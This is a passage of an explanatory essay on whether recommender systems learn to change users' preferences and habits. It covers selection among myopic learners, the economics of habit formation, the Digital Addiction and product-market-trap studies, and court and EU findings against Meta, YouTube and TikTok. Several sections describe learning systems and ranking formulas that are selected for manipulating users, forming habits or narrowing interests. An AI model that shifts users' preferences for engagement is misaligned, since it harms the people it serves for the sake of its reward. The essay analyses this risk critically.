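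Learners trained without selection almost always defected. With population-based training, they often cooperated when the population was large and the intervals were short. As the table shows, a learner that has been cooperating scores 0 at selection, and one that has been defecting scores −0.5. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though each learner's own training pushes it to defect.

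This can also happen without selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning alone with γ = 0, and 10 of 30 learners ended up cooperating most of the time. These learners usually repeated their last move, so they mostly compared the reward of 0 for repeated cooperation with the −0.5 for repeated defection. This required a special starting set-up, without which the learners always learned to defect.

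Another test used a system that only makes predictions, like most ranking models. It predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting above 0.5 for one number made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. If the other number normally had a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 would add about 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step and remove 1 at the next. Population-based training again produced learners that predicted above 0.5, even though this increased their immediate error.

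The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that gives up reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner. In both tests this cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection, although populations of ten learners with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. In this simulation, showing an article to one type of user makes that type more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less. Selecting the most accurate of 20 learners every ten steps improved predictions, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it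 was unsuited to this task because the copies of the service grew different from one another, so the best behaviour in one could be wrong in another.

### Companies as selectors

A company that keeps whichever ranking formula wins a long experiment is also selecting among myopic systems. Suppose it tests 20 formulas for six months, each on its own group of users, and one happens to rank posts higher if they draw people into a nightly argument. If that formula's users return most often, the company adopts it and tests 20 variations of it. The company can do this without knowing why the formula won, and the ranker still scores one post at a time.

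Companies select in roughly this way. Cunningham writes that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. Individual teams often have short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Ranking by predicted clicks and replies is myopic, but companies keep it because it raises long-run daily use. In the experiments he summarizes, the increase over a chronological feed is typically 1% to 9%.

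Part of this selection is automated. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) describes a method that uses the results of randomized experiments to choose which settings to try next. By then, Facebook had run dozens of these searches, including one to tune a ranking system. Such a search favours slow changes in users only if each experiment runs long enough for them to affect the result, or if the company predicts the long-run result from early data. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites a study of such predictions across 200 Netflix experiments.

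Selection by experiment is much weaker than training, though. Comparing two formulas answers one yes-or-no question, and *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019) notes that each experiment can require millions of samples. Such experiments might show that more notifications bring people back, but they are unlikely to produce a detailed plan for changing someone's politics.

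A company that retrains its click model every night may narrow its own feed, as Pinterest's engineers noticed, but retraining alone doesn't favour models that changed users in profitable ways. That requires the company to compare several versions by their results and keep the best.

A company could imitate context swapping by reassigning users to a different formula every day. No formula would then benefit from what it had done to its users the day before. But the company would also miss the delayed harm from clickbait, because it would show up in other formulas' results. Facebook and YouTube were able to detect such harm by keeping the same people on the same formula for months, but doing so would also allow selection to favour formulas that form habits.

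The evidence for the company-level argument is incomplete. Krueger and colleagues showed the mechanism in small simulations, and Cunningham's account shows that companies select for retention. Neither shows that this selection has produced a ranking formula that succeeds by changing what users want.

### Why the reward matters as systems improve

A side effect can do as much harm as a rewarded effect, but it need not grow as a system becomes more capable. Suppose each strategy open to a system would change a user's later clicks by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the system ignores this effect when choosing a strategy, the average change is 0, however many strategies it compares. A system that picks the strategy with the largest effect produces an average change of about 1.5 when it compares 10 strategies, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.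 If these changes are bad for the user, this second system does more harm as it gets better at searching.

Side effects can also grow with capability if the strategies that get the most immediate clicks tend to change people the most. If the correlation between immediate clicks and change were 0.5, a myopic system that chose among 1,000 strategies by their immediate clicks would change people by an average of about 1.6, half as much as the system rewarded for changing them. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, large errors in the recommender's knowledge of the user slowed the drift, but small errors sped it up by leading the recommender to try items whose appeal grew faster.

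The news simulation fits the idea that a system must be capable to produce the effects it is rewarded for. Learners under selection changed users less than ordinary learners of the same accuracy when that accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. A test on a weak system could therefore make selection look harmless.

Side effects should also be easier to correct in a myopic system. If a company adds variety to a feed and people's interests stop narrowing, a system rewarded for narrower interests would gain from finding another way to narrow them, but a myopic system would not.

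### What myopia gives up

Carroll and colleagues cite Luke Thorburn's 2022 discussion of recommenders as an example of the myopic approach. They object that myopia leaves clickbait in place and makes systems less capable than those that plan ahead, and that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) also argues that myopia artificially limits a system and still allows unwanted changes in users' preferences. It proposes predicting those changes before deployment and training the system to avoid them.

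The loss of capability matters most in services meant to influence their users, such as the educational assistants and therapy chatbots that Carroll and colleagues mention. Suppose users of a language app rate a review quiz 5 and a grammar lesson 2, but taking the lesson once raises their rating of every later quiz to 6. Offering the lesson lowers the current session's rating by 3 points and raises each later session's by 1, so it produces a higher total only over five or more sessions, and a myopic app would never offer it.

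Myopia at least leaves people free to change in other ways. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to keep them fixed. A system rewarded for keeping preferences fixed might hide a good argument to prevent it from changing the reader's mind, which a myopic system has no incentive to do.

People can also do some of the planning. The language app could stay myopic and still teach grammar if a teacher set the order of the lessons and the system chose only the exercises within each one. This is realistic when someone knows in advance what users should learn, as with Spanish grammar, but it is much harder for a video feed.

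## When does a patient platform profit from forming habits?

Before recommender systems existed, economists studied the idea that a company might give up some use now to get more later. They looked at markets for cigarettes and alcohol, where past purchases affect how much people want to buy next. Their standard model begins with the consumer.

### How past use raises present use

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that what someone gets out of a good depends on how much she consumes now and on a habit stock, *S*, built up by her past consumption. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate

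$$\dot S = c - \delta S$$

Here *c* is current consumption and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. If someone watches an hour of videos a day and her stock fades by 10% per day, the stock levels off at 10 hours, when each day's viewing replaces what fades. A week without videos would then cut the stock by about half.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. The technical name for this property is adjacent complementarity. It takes more than a habit stock that makes the next hour more appealing. A consumer who looks ahead also knows that the next hour will add to the stock, and she may hold back if a larger stock would hurt her. Near a steady level of consumption, the appeal wins when

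$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

The coefficient α<sub>*cS*</sub> measures how much the stock raises the appeal of consuming more, and −α<sub>*SS*</sub> measures how quickly the burden of extra stock increases as the stock grows. The consumer discounts the future at rate σ. A high σ or δ makes the inequality easier to satisfy, because later costs matter less to someone who discounts them heavily or whose stock fades fast. For someone who ignores the future, any positive α<sub>*cS*</sub> is enough.

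The definition covers both harmful habits, like heavy drinking, where the stock makes later life worse, and beneficial ones, like jogging, where it makes later life better.

Strong habits can also have a threshold below which consumption falls to zero and above which it climbs towards a high level. A temporary push past it can then have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy's example is a soldier who starts drinking under the stress of Vietnam and is still hooked after the stress ends. For an app with such a threshold, a few weeks of reminders might turn a casual user into a nightly one.

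### Why a seller accepts an early loss

If past consumption raises present consumption, a discount today also increases sales after it ends. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimated that a 10% price rise lasting one period cuts cigarette consumption by 3% in that period and 1.5% in the next. If price cuts work the same way in reverse, a third of the extra sales over the two periods would come after the discount ended. A seller who looked only at the first period might reject a profitable discount.

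A free platform can't cut its price to form habits, but it can give up some immediate use. It might replace some of tonight's most clickable videos with the first episodes of serials. Fewer people would click on them, but those who did would have a reason to open the app again tomorrow.

In this hypothetical model, a plain feed gets 1 unit of use per period. A habit-forming feed gets 0.8 + 0.05*h* units, where *h* is the habit stock. The stock starts at 0, and each period it keeps 90% of its previous level and gains 1.

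| Period | Habit stock | Use | Total use so far | Plain feed's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0.972 | 4.45 | 5 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1.005 | 5.46 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 1.126 | 10.87 | 11 |
| 11 | 6.86 | 1.143 | 12.01 | 12 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 1.239 | 22.85 | 21 |

The habit-forming feed gets more use per period than the plain feed from period 5 onwards, but its total use doesn't overtake the plain feed's until period 11, which is the twelfth period because numbering starts at 0. If a period is a week, the plain feed would be ahead after an 11-week experiment and the habit-forming feed after a 12-week one.

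With discounting, each period is a small investment. The feed gives up 0.2 units of use and adds one unit to the habit stock. That unit raises use by 0.05 in the next period, by 0.9 × 0.05 in the one after, and so on. The investment pays if

$$\frac{0.05\,\gamma}{1-0.9\,\gamma} > 0.2, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma > \frac{0.2}{0.23} \approx 0.87$$

This is an effective horizon of just under eight periods. At γ = 0.8, the habit-forming feed has a discounted total of 4.71, compared with 5 for the plain feed. At γ = 0.95, the habit-forming feed's total is 22.6, compared with 20 for the plain feed.

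Even a patient platform profits from forming a habit only if the habit lasts. If the habit stock kept only 75% of its level from one period to the next, each unit would add at most 0.2 units of later use, and the investment would be unprofitable at any discount factor below 1.

In the earlier constructed example, the honest feed beat the clickbait feed only when γ exceeded about 0.952 per session. If a period here is also one session, any horizon long enough to make the honest feed win in that example would also reward the habit-forming feed.

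### The same use, with and without harm

The model so far counts only use, so user value has to be added separately. Suppose that each unit of use is worth 1 to the user, that each unit of habit stock subtracts 0.08 per period through lost sleep, and that spending the time elsewhere would be worth 0.7 to her. The habit-forming feed's value to her then starts at 0.8 in period 0, falls below 0.7 in period 4 and approaches 0.5. If the serial were a language course, and each unit of stock instead added 0.08 through what she had learned, the feed's value to her would rise towards 2.1. The company would record the same use in both cases.

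In the harmful case, she may keep using the app even after it has made her worse off. If she skips a period, she still loses sleep from the habit she already has, and she misses out on use that the habit has made more appealing. Once the stock is near 10, quitting gives her a value of about −0.1 in the first period, compared with 0.5 for continuing. Her value recovers towards 0.7 if she stays away. But if she can only quit for good or continue for good, quitting gives the higher discounted total only if her discount factor is above about 0.97. Before she started, a discount factor above 0.83 would have been enough to make her decline.

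A user with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore refuse the app if she foresaw the habit, but would have good reason to stay once she had it. Her continued use shows that staying is better than quitting now, but not that she was right to start.

### Users who foresee the habit and users who don't

Becker and Murphy assume that people foresee the harm a habit will do them. Their consumer faces a "full price" for a harmful good, which is the money price plus the later cost of the habit, and consumes only if the good is worth that much to her. For this reason, according to the Cato Institute's *Smoking internalities*, addiction by itself doesn't overturn the usual economic conclusion that informed, forward-looking people smoke only when they expect the gains to outweigh the costs. A platform whose users have this foresight has to offer enough to make up for the harm they expect.

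The assumption also removes the conflict between Bob's preferences before and after a recommender turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Becker and Murphy's consumer has one fixed set of preferences covering every level of habit, so her present and future selves agree on the plan.

Critics objected that rational addicts would be happy, whereas many real addicts are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because an event such as a divorce made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare a smoker who says she wants to quit but can't with a single person who says he wants to marry but can't, and argue that each will change once the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term difficulties.

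Their evidence for foresight is that cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. That shows that many people respond to news about distant harm, but not that they foresee their own habits. The later cigarette study offers more direct evidence. It found that a one-period price rise also lowers consumption by about 0.7% in the period before it, as we would expect if smokers cut down in advance because they know that smoking now will make them want more when it costs more.

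A company can profit in a different way from people who don't foresee the habit. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) models customers who don't realize that consuming one unit will make them more likely to want the next. The most profitable scheme charges them more than cost at high volumes, which they don't expect to reach. A free app could do something similar by showing few ads to new users and many to regular ones.

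For these customers, choosing to start isn't evidence that the service will leave them better off. The user in the constructed example would join because the feed is worth 0.8 at first, and she would be wrong about what comes later. A very impatient user would make the same choice with full knowledge, and by Becker and Murphy's standard she would be right. Whether a habit-forming feed harms its users therefore depends partly on what they expected, and the company can't tell from their usage which kind of user it has.

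### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) tested what people expect and whether they act on it. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps.

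A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That is $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. About a third of the reduction therefore remained in the first three weeks and about a fifth in the next three, as we would expect if the habit stock fades slowly.

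Participants learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began. Someone who took her habit into account would have started cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. But participants cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day during those three weeks, 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for habit. Most of the reduction came early, although it should have grown as the payments approached. Yet participants' forecasts of their use after the payments ended closely matched the lasting effect. They seemed to know that the apps were habit-forming but mostly ignored it when deciding how much to use them.

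If people know that a habit will harm them but don't act on that knowledge, a company could exploit them almost as easily as if they knew nothing about the harm, because it doesn't have to compensate people for harm that doesn't affect their choices.

In a separate random assignment, 60% of participants could set daily time limits on their apps, which most of them couldn't override immediately. The limits were optional, but 78% still had ones strict enough to bind in the last weeks of the study. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. This is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's consumer, who sticks to her own plan and so has no reason to pay to restrict herself.

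Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. Their best estimate is that without such problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The limits alone accounted for 22 of those minutes. The rest comes from the model, in which unplanned use also builds a habit that makes more of it likely.

### How far to trust the 31%

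The 31% figure is an extrapolation based on assumptions, including that habits fade by a constant proportion in each period and that demand is linear. Allcott and colleagues report that most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects. The sample is another weakness, because participants had answered an advertisement during the first months of the pandemic, when 88% of them said they were using their phones more. The researchers also used surveys to guide participants through setting limits, and they suspect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

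People who choose limits in an experiment may be trying to please the experimenter, as studies of one-off commitments have found. Allcott and colleagues answer that their participants kept the limits for weeks, and that the value people placed on the payment scheme implied even larger self-control problems. The payments might instead have had a lasting effect because some people deleted an app or found something better to do. That would reduce later use even without a habit stock, and a company's retention figures would still fall.

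It is also unclear how much better off people were. Those with limits moved 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps on the same phone. The payments improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which is only marginally significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The gains were in concentration rather than happiness. But both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones.

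The experiment didn't vary what the apps displayed, so it shows that the apps are habit-forming as people use them but doesn't measure how much of the habit comes from ranking. Web browsers, which don't rank a feed, accounted for 44 of the original 153 minutes.

In a June 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, the same economists attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction. That figure comes from the 2020 experiment, so the brief isn't a replication.

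### What courts and regulators have found

Internal documents disclosed in court offer some evidence of how patient companies are. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, alleged that using YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine had led to addiction and contributed to depression. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The verdict was not unanimous, and both companies said they would appeal. In June, the judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

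Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping young users. According to the Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), one read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another reportedly showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

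If these reports are accurate, people at Meta were thinking about retention over years, a much longer horizon than that of any ranking model described so far. But the quotation doesn't mention habit. A company might want users at 11 because their friends will follow them, and 11-year-olds might return to Instagram because their friends are already there. Neither document shows that a recommender learned to form habits or that anyone set its horizon for that purpose.

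The verdict is similarly limited as evidence. The Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explained that the plaintiff had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, and YouTube argued that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endlessly scrolling video feed. Jurors were told to disregard the posts and videos she saw, because US law shields platforms from liability for other people's content. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, which can build a habit however long the ranking system's optimization horizon is.

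European regulators have focused on similar features at TikTok. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that the app's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. It also says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

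Retention metrics reward frequent opening of the app, and retention is one of TikTok's two key metrics, according to Moehring and colleagues. A rise in visits could therefore count as a success for TikTok and a warning sign for the European Commission. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*, and the Commission has not reached a final decision.

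The Commission also considers TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. The limits in the phone experiment were mostly harder to override, which may be one reason they worked. A company that optimizes for use has little incentive to offer limits that are hard to override.

In November 2026, the Commission made a further preliminary finding about "rabbit holes". According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends, even when they are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok allegedly failed to properly assess or reduce this risk. The Commission doesn't have to show that TikTok planned the effect, and a myopic recommender could produce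 it by following each user's latest clicks.

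## Do user exit and competition restrain manipulation?

People who dislike what TikTok's feed does to them can delete the app without waiting for the European Commission to act. The further ahead a company plans, the more lost revenue it counts when a user leaves for good. If habit-forming feeds drive enough users away, the companies that plan furthest ahead should avoid such feeds.

### When departures cost more than the habit earns

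In the earlier constructed example, the plain feed gets 1 unit of use per period, while the habit-forming feed starts at 0.8 and approaches 1.3. Suppose that each user of the habit-forming feed also has a probability *q* of quitting for good after each period, and that nobody quits the plain feed. Those who remain provide 1.3 − 0.5 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup> units in period *t*, so the expected discounted total per original user is

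$$\frac{1.3}{1-\gamma(1-q)} - \frac{0.5}{1-0.9\,\gamma(1-q)}$$

At γ = 0.95, this total falls below the plain feed's 20 once *q*, the share of users lost per period, exceeds about 0.6%, which makes the habit unprofitable.

| γ | Plain feed | Habit-forming feed, nobody quits | Habit-forming feed, 0.5% quit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 125.4 | 82.5 |

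With *q* fixed at 0.5%, the company gains from the habit-forming feed at γ = 0.95 but not at 0.90 or 0.99. At 0.90, the habit adds so little that a few departures cancel the gain. At 0.99, the company also counts departures long after the habit has stopped growing, and 39% of the original users have left after 100 periods. The company gains only when γ is between about 0.917 and 0.972, or effective horizons of 12 to 36 periods. Exit can therefore restrain a very patient company but not a moderately patient one.

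Experiments have a similar limitation. If the company adds up use without discounting, the habit-forming feed wins any test that lasts between 16 and 87 periods. With weekly periods, a 12-month holdout of the kind Moehring and colleagues recommend would favour that feed.

The restraint on the most patient company also depends on assuming that nobody leaves the plain feed. Suppose that 5% of users leave either feed each period for unrelated reasons, such as a new job, on top of the 0.5% who quit because of the habit. Patience then matters less, because more users would leave soon anyway. Even a company that didn't discount at all would get 20 units from the plain feed and 20.4 from the habit-forming one, the same totals as in the middle row of the table.

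### Users who don't leave

Holding *q* fixed favors the argument for exit, because a habit makes quitting harder. If users had a 0.5% chance of quitting in each of the first ten periods and nobody quit after that, the habit-forming feed would yield 119.5 units at γ = 0.99, compared with 100 for the plain feed. The most patient company would then prefer to form the habit after all.

For exit to restrain manipulation, users also have to notice a change and object to it. Someone whose time on an app each evening has grown from 20 minutes to 90 over a year might blame her tiredness on work. Once the feed has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he likes what it shows him and has less reason to quit than before. A system that learned from departures would be rewarded for changing people slowly enough that few of them left.

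Friends are another reason users stay on a platform. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured their effect in experiments with American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025). The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The researchers made each student a series of offers to give up the platform for four weeks, under payment rules that made it in the student's interest to answer honestly. They asked about quitting alone, quitting when all participating students at the same university had also received an offer to quit, and taking all of these students off the platform together.

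| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment required when the others also receive offers | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay to have everyone quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather have everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The average user is $24 worse off when everyone on campus uses TikTok than when nobody does. Quitting alone would leave her another $55 worse off, so she stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users who wished the platform didn't exist why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

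In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same economists point out that a company can raise demand by making life without its product worse. For example, X hides full threads from people who don't have an account. A feed optimized for retention could do something similar by promoting posts that people would feel left out for missing, such as a video all their friends will be talking about. A longer optimization horizon wouldn't discourage this, because the people made unhappy this way don't leave.

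### How solid is the trap?

The students who took part may dislike the platforms more than others do. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to participate. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. While 39% is still a large minority, the gap suggests that the averages in the table overstate the problem.

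The researchers told participants that the collective shutdown would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never came close, so no shutdown took place. They concede that this method may come close to deception. Instagram participants put the chance of a shutdown at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result.

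The questions also used different scales. Answers about quitting alone could fall only slightly below zero, whereas answers about quitting together could go as low as −$200. Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether this mattered by assigning a value of −$210 to everyone who would quit alone for nothing. The average payment required to quit alone was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. They also ran the experiment with map apps, which people valued positively even when everyone would lose them, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies is unlikely to explain the results.

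The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. The median Instagram user would still have wanted about $10 to have everyone quit. On TikTok, 60% of users put a negative value on the platform's existence, but when asked directly, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Still, users of both platforms wanted far more money to quit alone than to quit together, which is the difference that matters for exit. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

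### Rivals that compete for time

Competition lets unhappy users switch to a better platform, but it also makes platforms compete for the time of users who stay. Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model both effects in *Addictive Platforms*. In their model, platforms are free and earn money in proportion to the time a consumer spends on them. Each platform first chooses how addictive to make its service, and the consumer then decides which platforms to join and how to divide her time between them. Making a service more addictive makes it less worthwhile overall but makes each extra minute on it more tempting.

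A platform that becomes too addictive loses her altogether, and a good rival makes it easier for her to refuse. But if she joins both, the more addictive one gets more of her time. The balance depends on how much time she has available. In one of Ichihashi and Kim's examples, a platform with addictiveness *d* gives her 1 − *e*<sup>−(*a*−*d*)</sup> for *a* units of attention, and each unit costs her 0.5. Solving it for two limits on her total attention gives:

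| Attention available | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | Her net benefit, one platform | Her net benefit, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

A user with only 0.5 units of time would spend all of it on a single platform even if it weren't addictive, so that platform gains nothing from being addictive. If there is a second platform, each can take time from the other, so both become more addictive and she ends up worse off than with one. If she has 1 unit of time, a single platform has more time to capture and becomes addictive enough to leave her with no net benefit. A second platform then makes her better off, because each has to be worth joining even if she already uses the other.

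The first row relies on the assumption that a platform with nothing to gain from addictiveness will choose none. Ichihashi and Kim show that this assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost something to build. When those features are expensive enough, competing platforms choose more addictiveness than coordinating platforms would, however much time people have. The platforms would earn more if they all agreed to a limit.

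This result depends on the consumer using several platforms at once, which economists call multi-homing. If she could join only one platform, competition would drive addictiveness to zero, since no platform could take time from her other apps. Being able to try a rival without leaving the first service can therefore make both services worse.

Consumers in the model foresee how addictive each service will be and can choose not to join. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people largely ignored habit formation when deciding how much to use their apps. If they ignore it when joining too, addictive platforms lose fewer users but still take time from their rivals. The platforms in the model also choose only once, so it doesn't show whether a patient company would act differently from an impatient one.

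An addictive rival can sometimes improve another service. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models competing platforms and allows for a case in which Instagram's competitor switches to extremely addictive content that lengthens sessions but makes people start fewer of them. Instagram may respond by showing fewer ads, and may give up so much profit that people use it more than before. Its users benefit from fewer ads, but whether the extra time is good for them depends on what they would otherwise have done with it.

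Governments could make leaving easier by requiring interoperability, which would let people on one service communicate with people on another. The ACCESS Act, which would require it, was reintroduced in the US Senate in May 2025 after earlier versions failed. It was still in committee when Bursztyn and colleagues published their policy brief in June 2026. They write that companies have an incentive to limit interoperability, and cite Meta's restrictions on Vine, a former video app, as an example. But they doubt that having more separate platforms would by itself free people from the trap. In their experiments, people who used several platforms placed a negative value on a platform's existence on average, as did people who used only one. The brief doesn't measure how many people would switch if they could still talk to their friends from another service, so it remains a prediction that interoperability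 would help people leave.

### What a system learns from people who leave

A recommender can learn from users' departures to serve people better. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) studies this with bandits, algorithms that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the rewards. In an ordinary bandit problem, the best policy is to keep choosing the option with the highest average reward, but that may no longer be true when bad recommendations make people leave.

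In a constructed example, half of a service's users like cooking and the other half like football. They click on their favourite topic with probability 0.9 and on the other with probability 0.1. Each time a recommendation gets no click, the user has a one-half chance of leaving permanently. Showing everyone only cooking gets an average of 9.1 clicks per user before they leave. Showing cooking first, then switching permanently to football if the first recommendation gets no click, gets 12.7. The paper proves that always choosing the same option can fall short of the best policy by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of users. In this example, always showing cooking loses an average of 3.6 clicks per user compared with switching.

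In this example, paying attention to departures helps both the company and the users. But it works because people leave soon after seeing something they don't want, so the same learning rule would do little against a nightly habit that keeps people from leaving.

Departures also change whose behaviour the system records. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service that new users keep joining while others leave. Some users get better recommendations than others, and some are more inclined to stay for reasons the system can't observe. Suppose the four combinations are equally common among new users, at 25% each. Once the mix of users stabilises, those who get good recommendations and are inclined to stay make up 56% of the users present, while those with neither advantage make up 6%.

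These proportions can mislead a company that tests a new ranking on its existing users. In one of Ma's simulations, a change raises the quality of recommendations for the poorly served group from 0.25 to about 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served group from 0.75 to about 0.70. The number of users rises for two periods because fewer people in the first group leave. Losses in the larger, well-served group build up more slowly. The total falls below its original level in the seventh period and eventually settles about 3.5% lower. Ma warns that if a period is a month, a test could still show a gain after half a year.

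Ma's model measures success by the number of users rather than how well off they are, but measures of users' welfare can also be distorted if the people a feed harms leave sooner than others. Suppose that a feed harms half of the people who join, and that 5% of the harmed users leave each week, compared with 1% of the others. After a year, harmed users make up about 10% of those who remain. If everyone answered honestly, surveys of current users would show satisfaction rising from 50% to about 90%, even though the feed had not improved for anyone. A system trained on the remaining users' clicks would also learn mostly from people the feed had not harmed.

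## What has been measured on real platforms?

Induced preference change is even harder to measure than satisfaction, because a platform records only what people choose from the options its recommender shows them.

Suppose that over a year, cooking videos go from 20% to 60% of what a woman watches, and their share of her feed rises by the same amount. The log would look the same whether the feed made her love cooking, she picked more or less at random from whatever appeared, or she started eating at home after having a baby and the feed adjusted to what she watched.

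Studies of feeds measure several things. Exposure is what the feed shows a user, and behaviour is what she does in response, such as watching a video or following an account. Attitudes are the opinions she reports, for example on gun control. Preferences are what she would choose if her options stayed the same. A feed can change her exposure, behaviour or attitudes without changing her preferences.

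Click counts can credit recommendations with behaviour they didn't cause. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) discusses earlier estimates that recommendations generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue. Those estimates counted every click on a recommendation, but someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

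### What each design can identify

| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized feeds | The effect of one feed compared with another | Effects slower than the experiment |
| Long-term holdouts | Slow effects, usually on how much people use the service | Whether their wishes changed, unless someone also asks them |
| Automated accounts | What the feed shows after a given viewing history | Any effect on people |
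| Surveys outside the platform | Opinions and wishes, including those of people who left | What caused them, unless combined with random assignment |

People change for reasons unrelated to a platform. Random assignment accounts for this because both groups live through the same outside events, such as elections and changes of season. Without it, researchers have to guess what would have happened otherwise. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences. It covered more than 50,000 readers but only a biased fraction of the data that the recommender used, so a trend could also come from a change in which readers the data included.

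### What bots reveal about exposure

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, ran automated viewers on more than 150 Google accounts. They cleared each account's history and had the bot watch videos that a real person had watched, for half as long as that person did. Unlike real viewers, several bots can be given the same history and then made to behave differently. A summary by Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, says that YouTube quickly "forgot" a bot's extremist history once the bot switched to moderate videos.

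This suggests that YouTube's feed doesn't lock viewers in. But the bot was programmed to switch, and a person who had watched extremist videos for a year might no longer want to.

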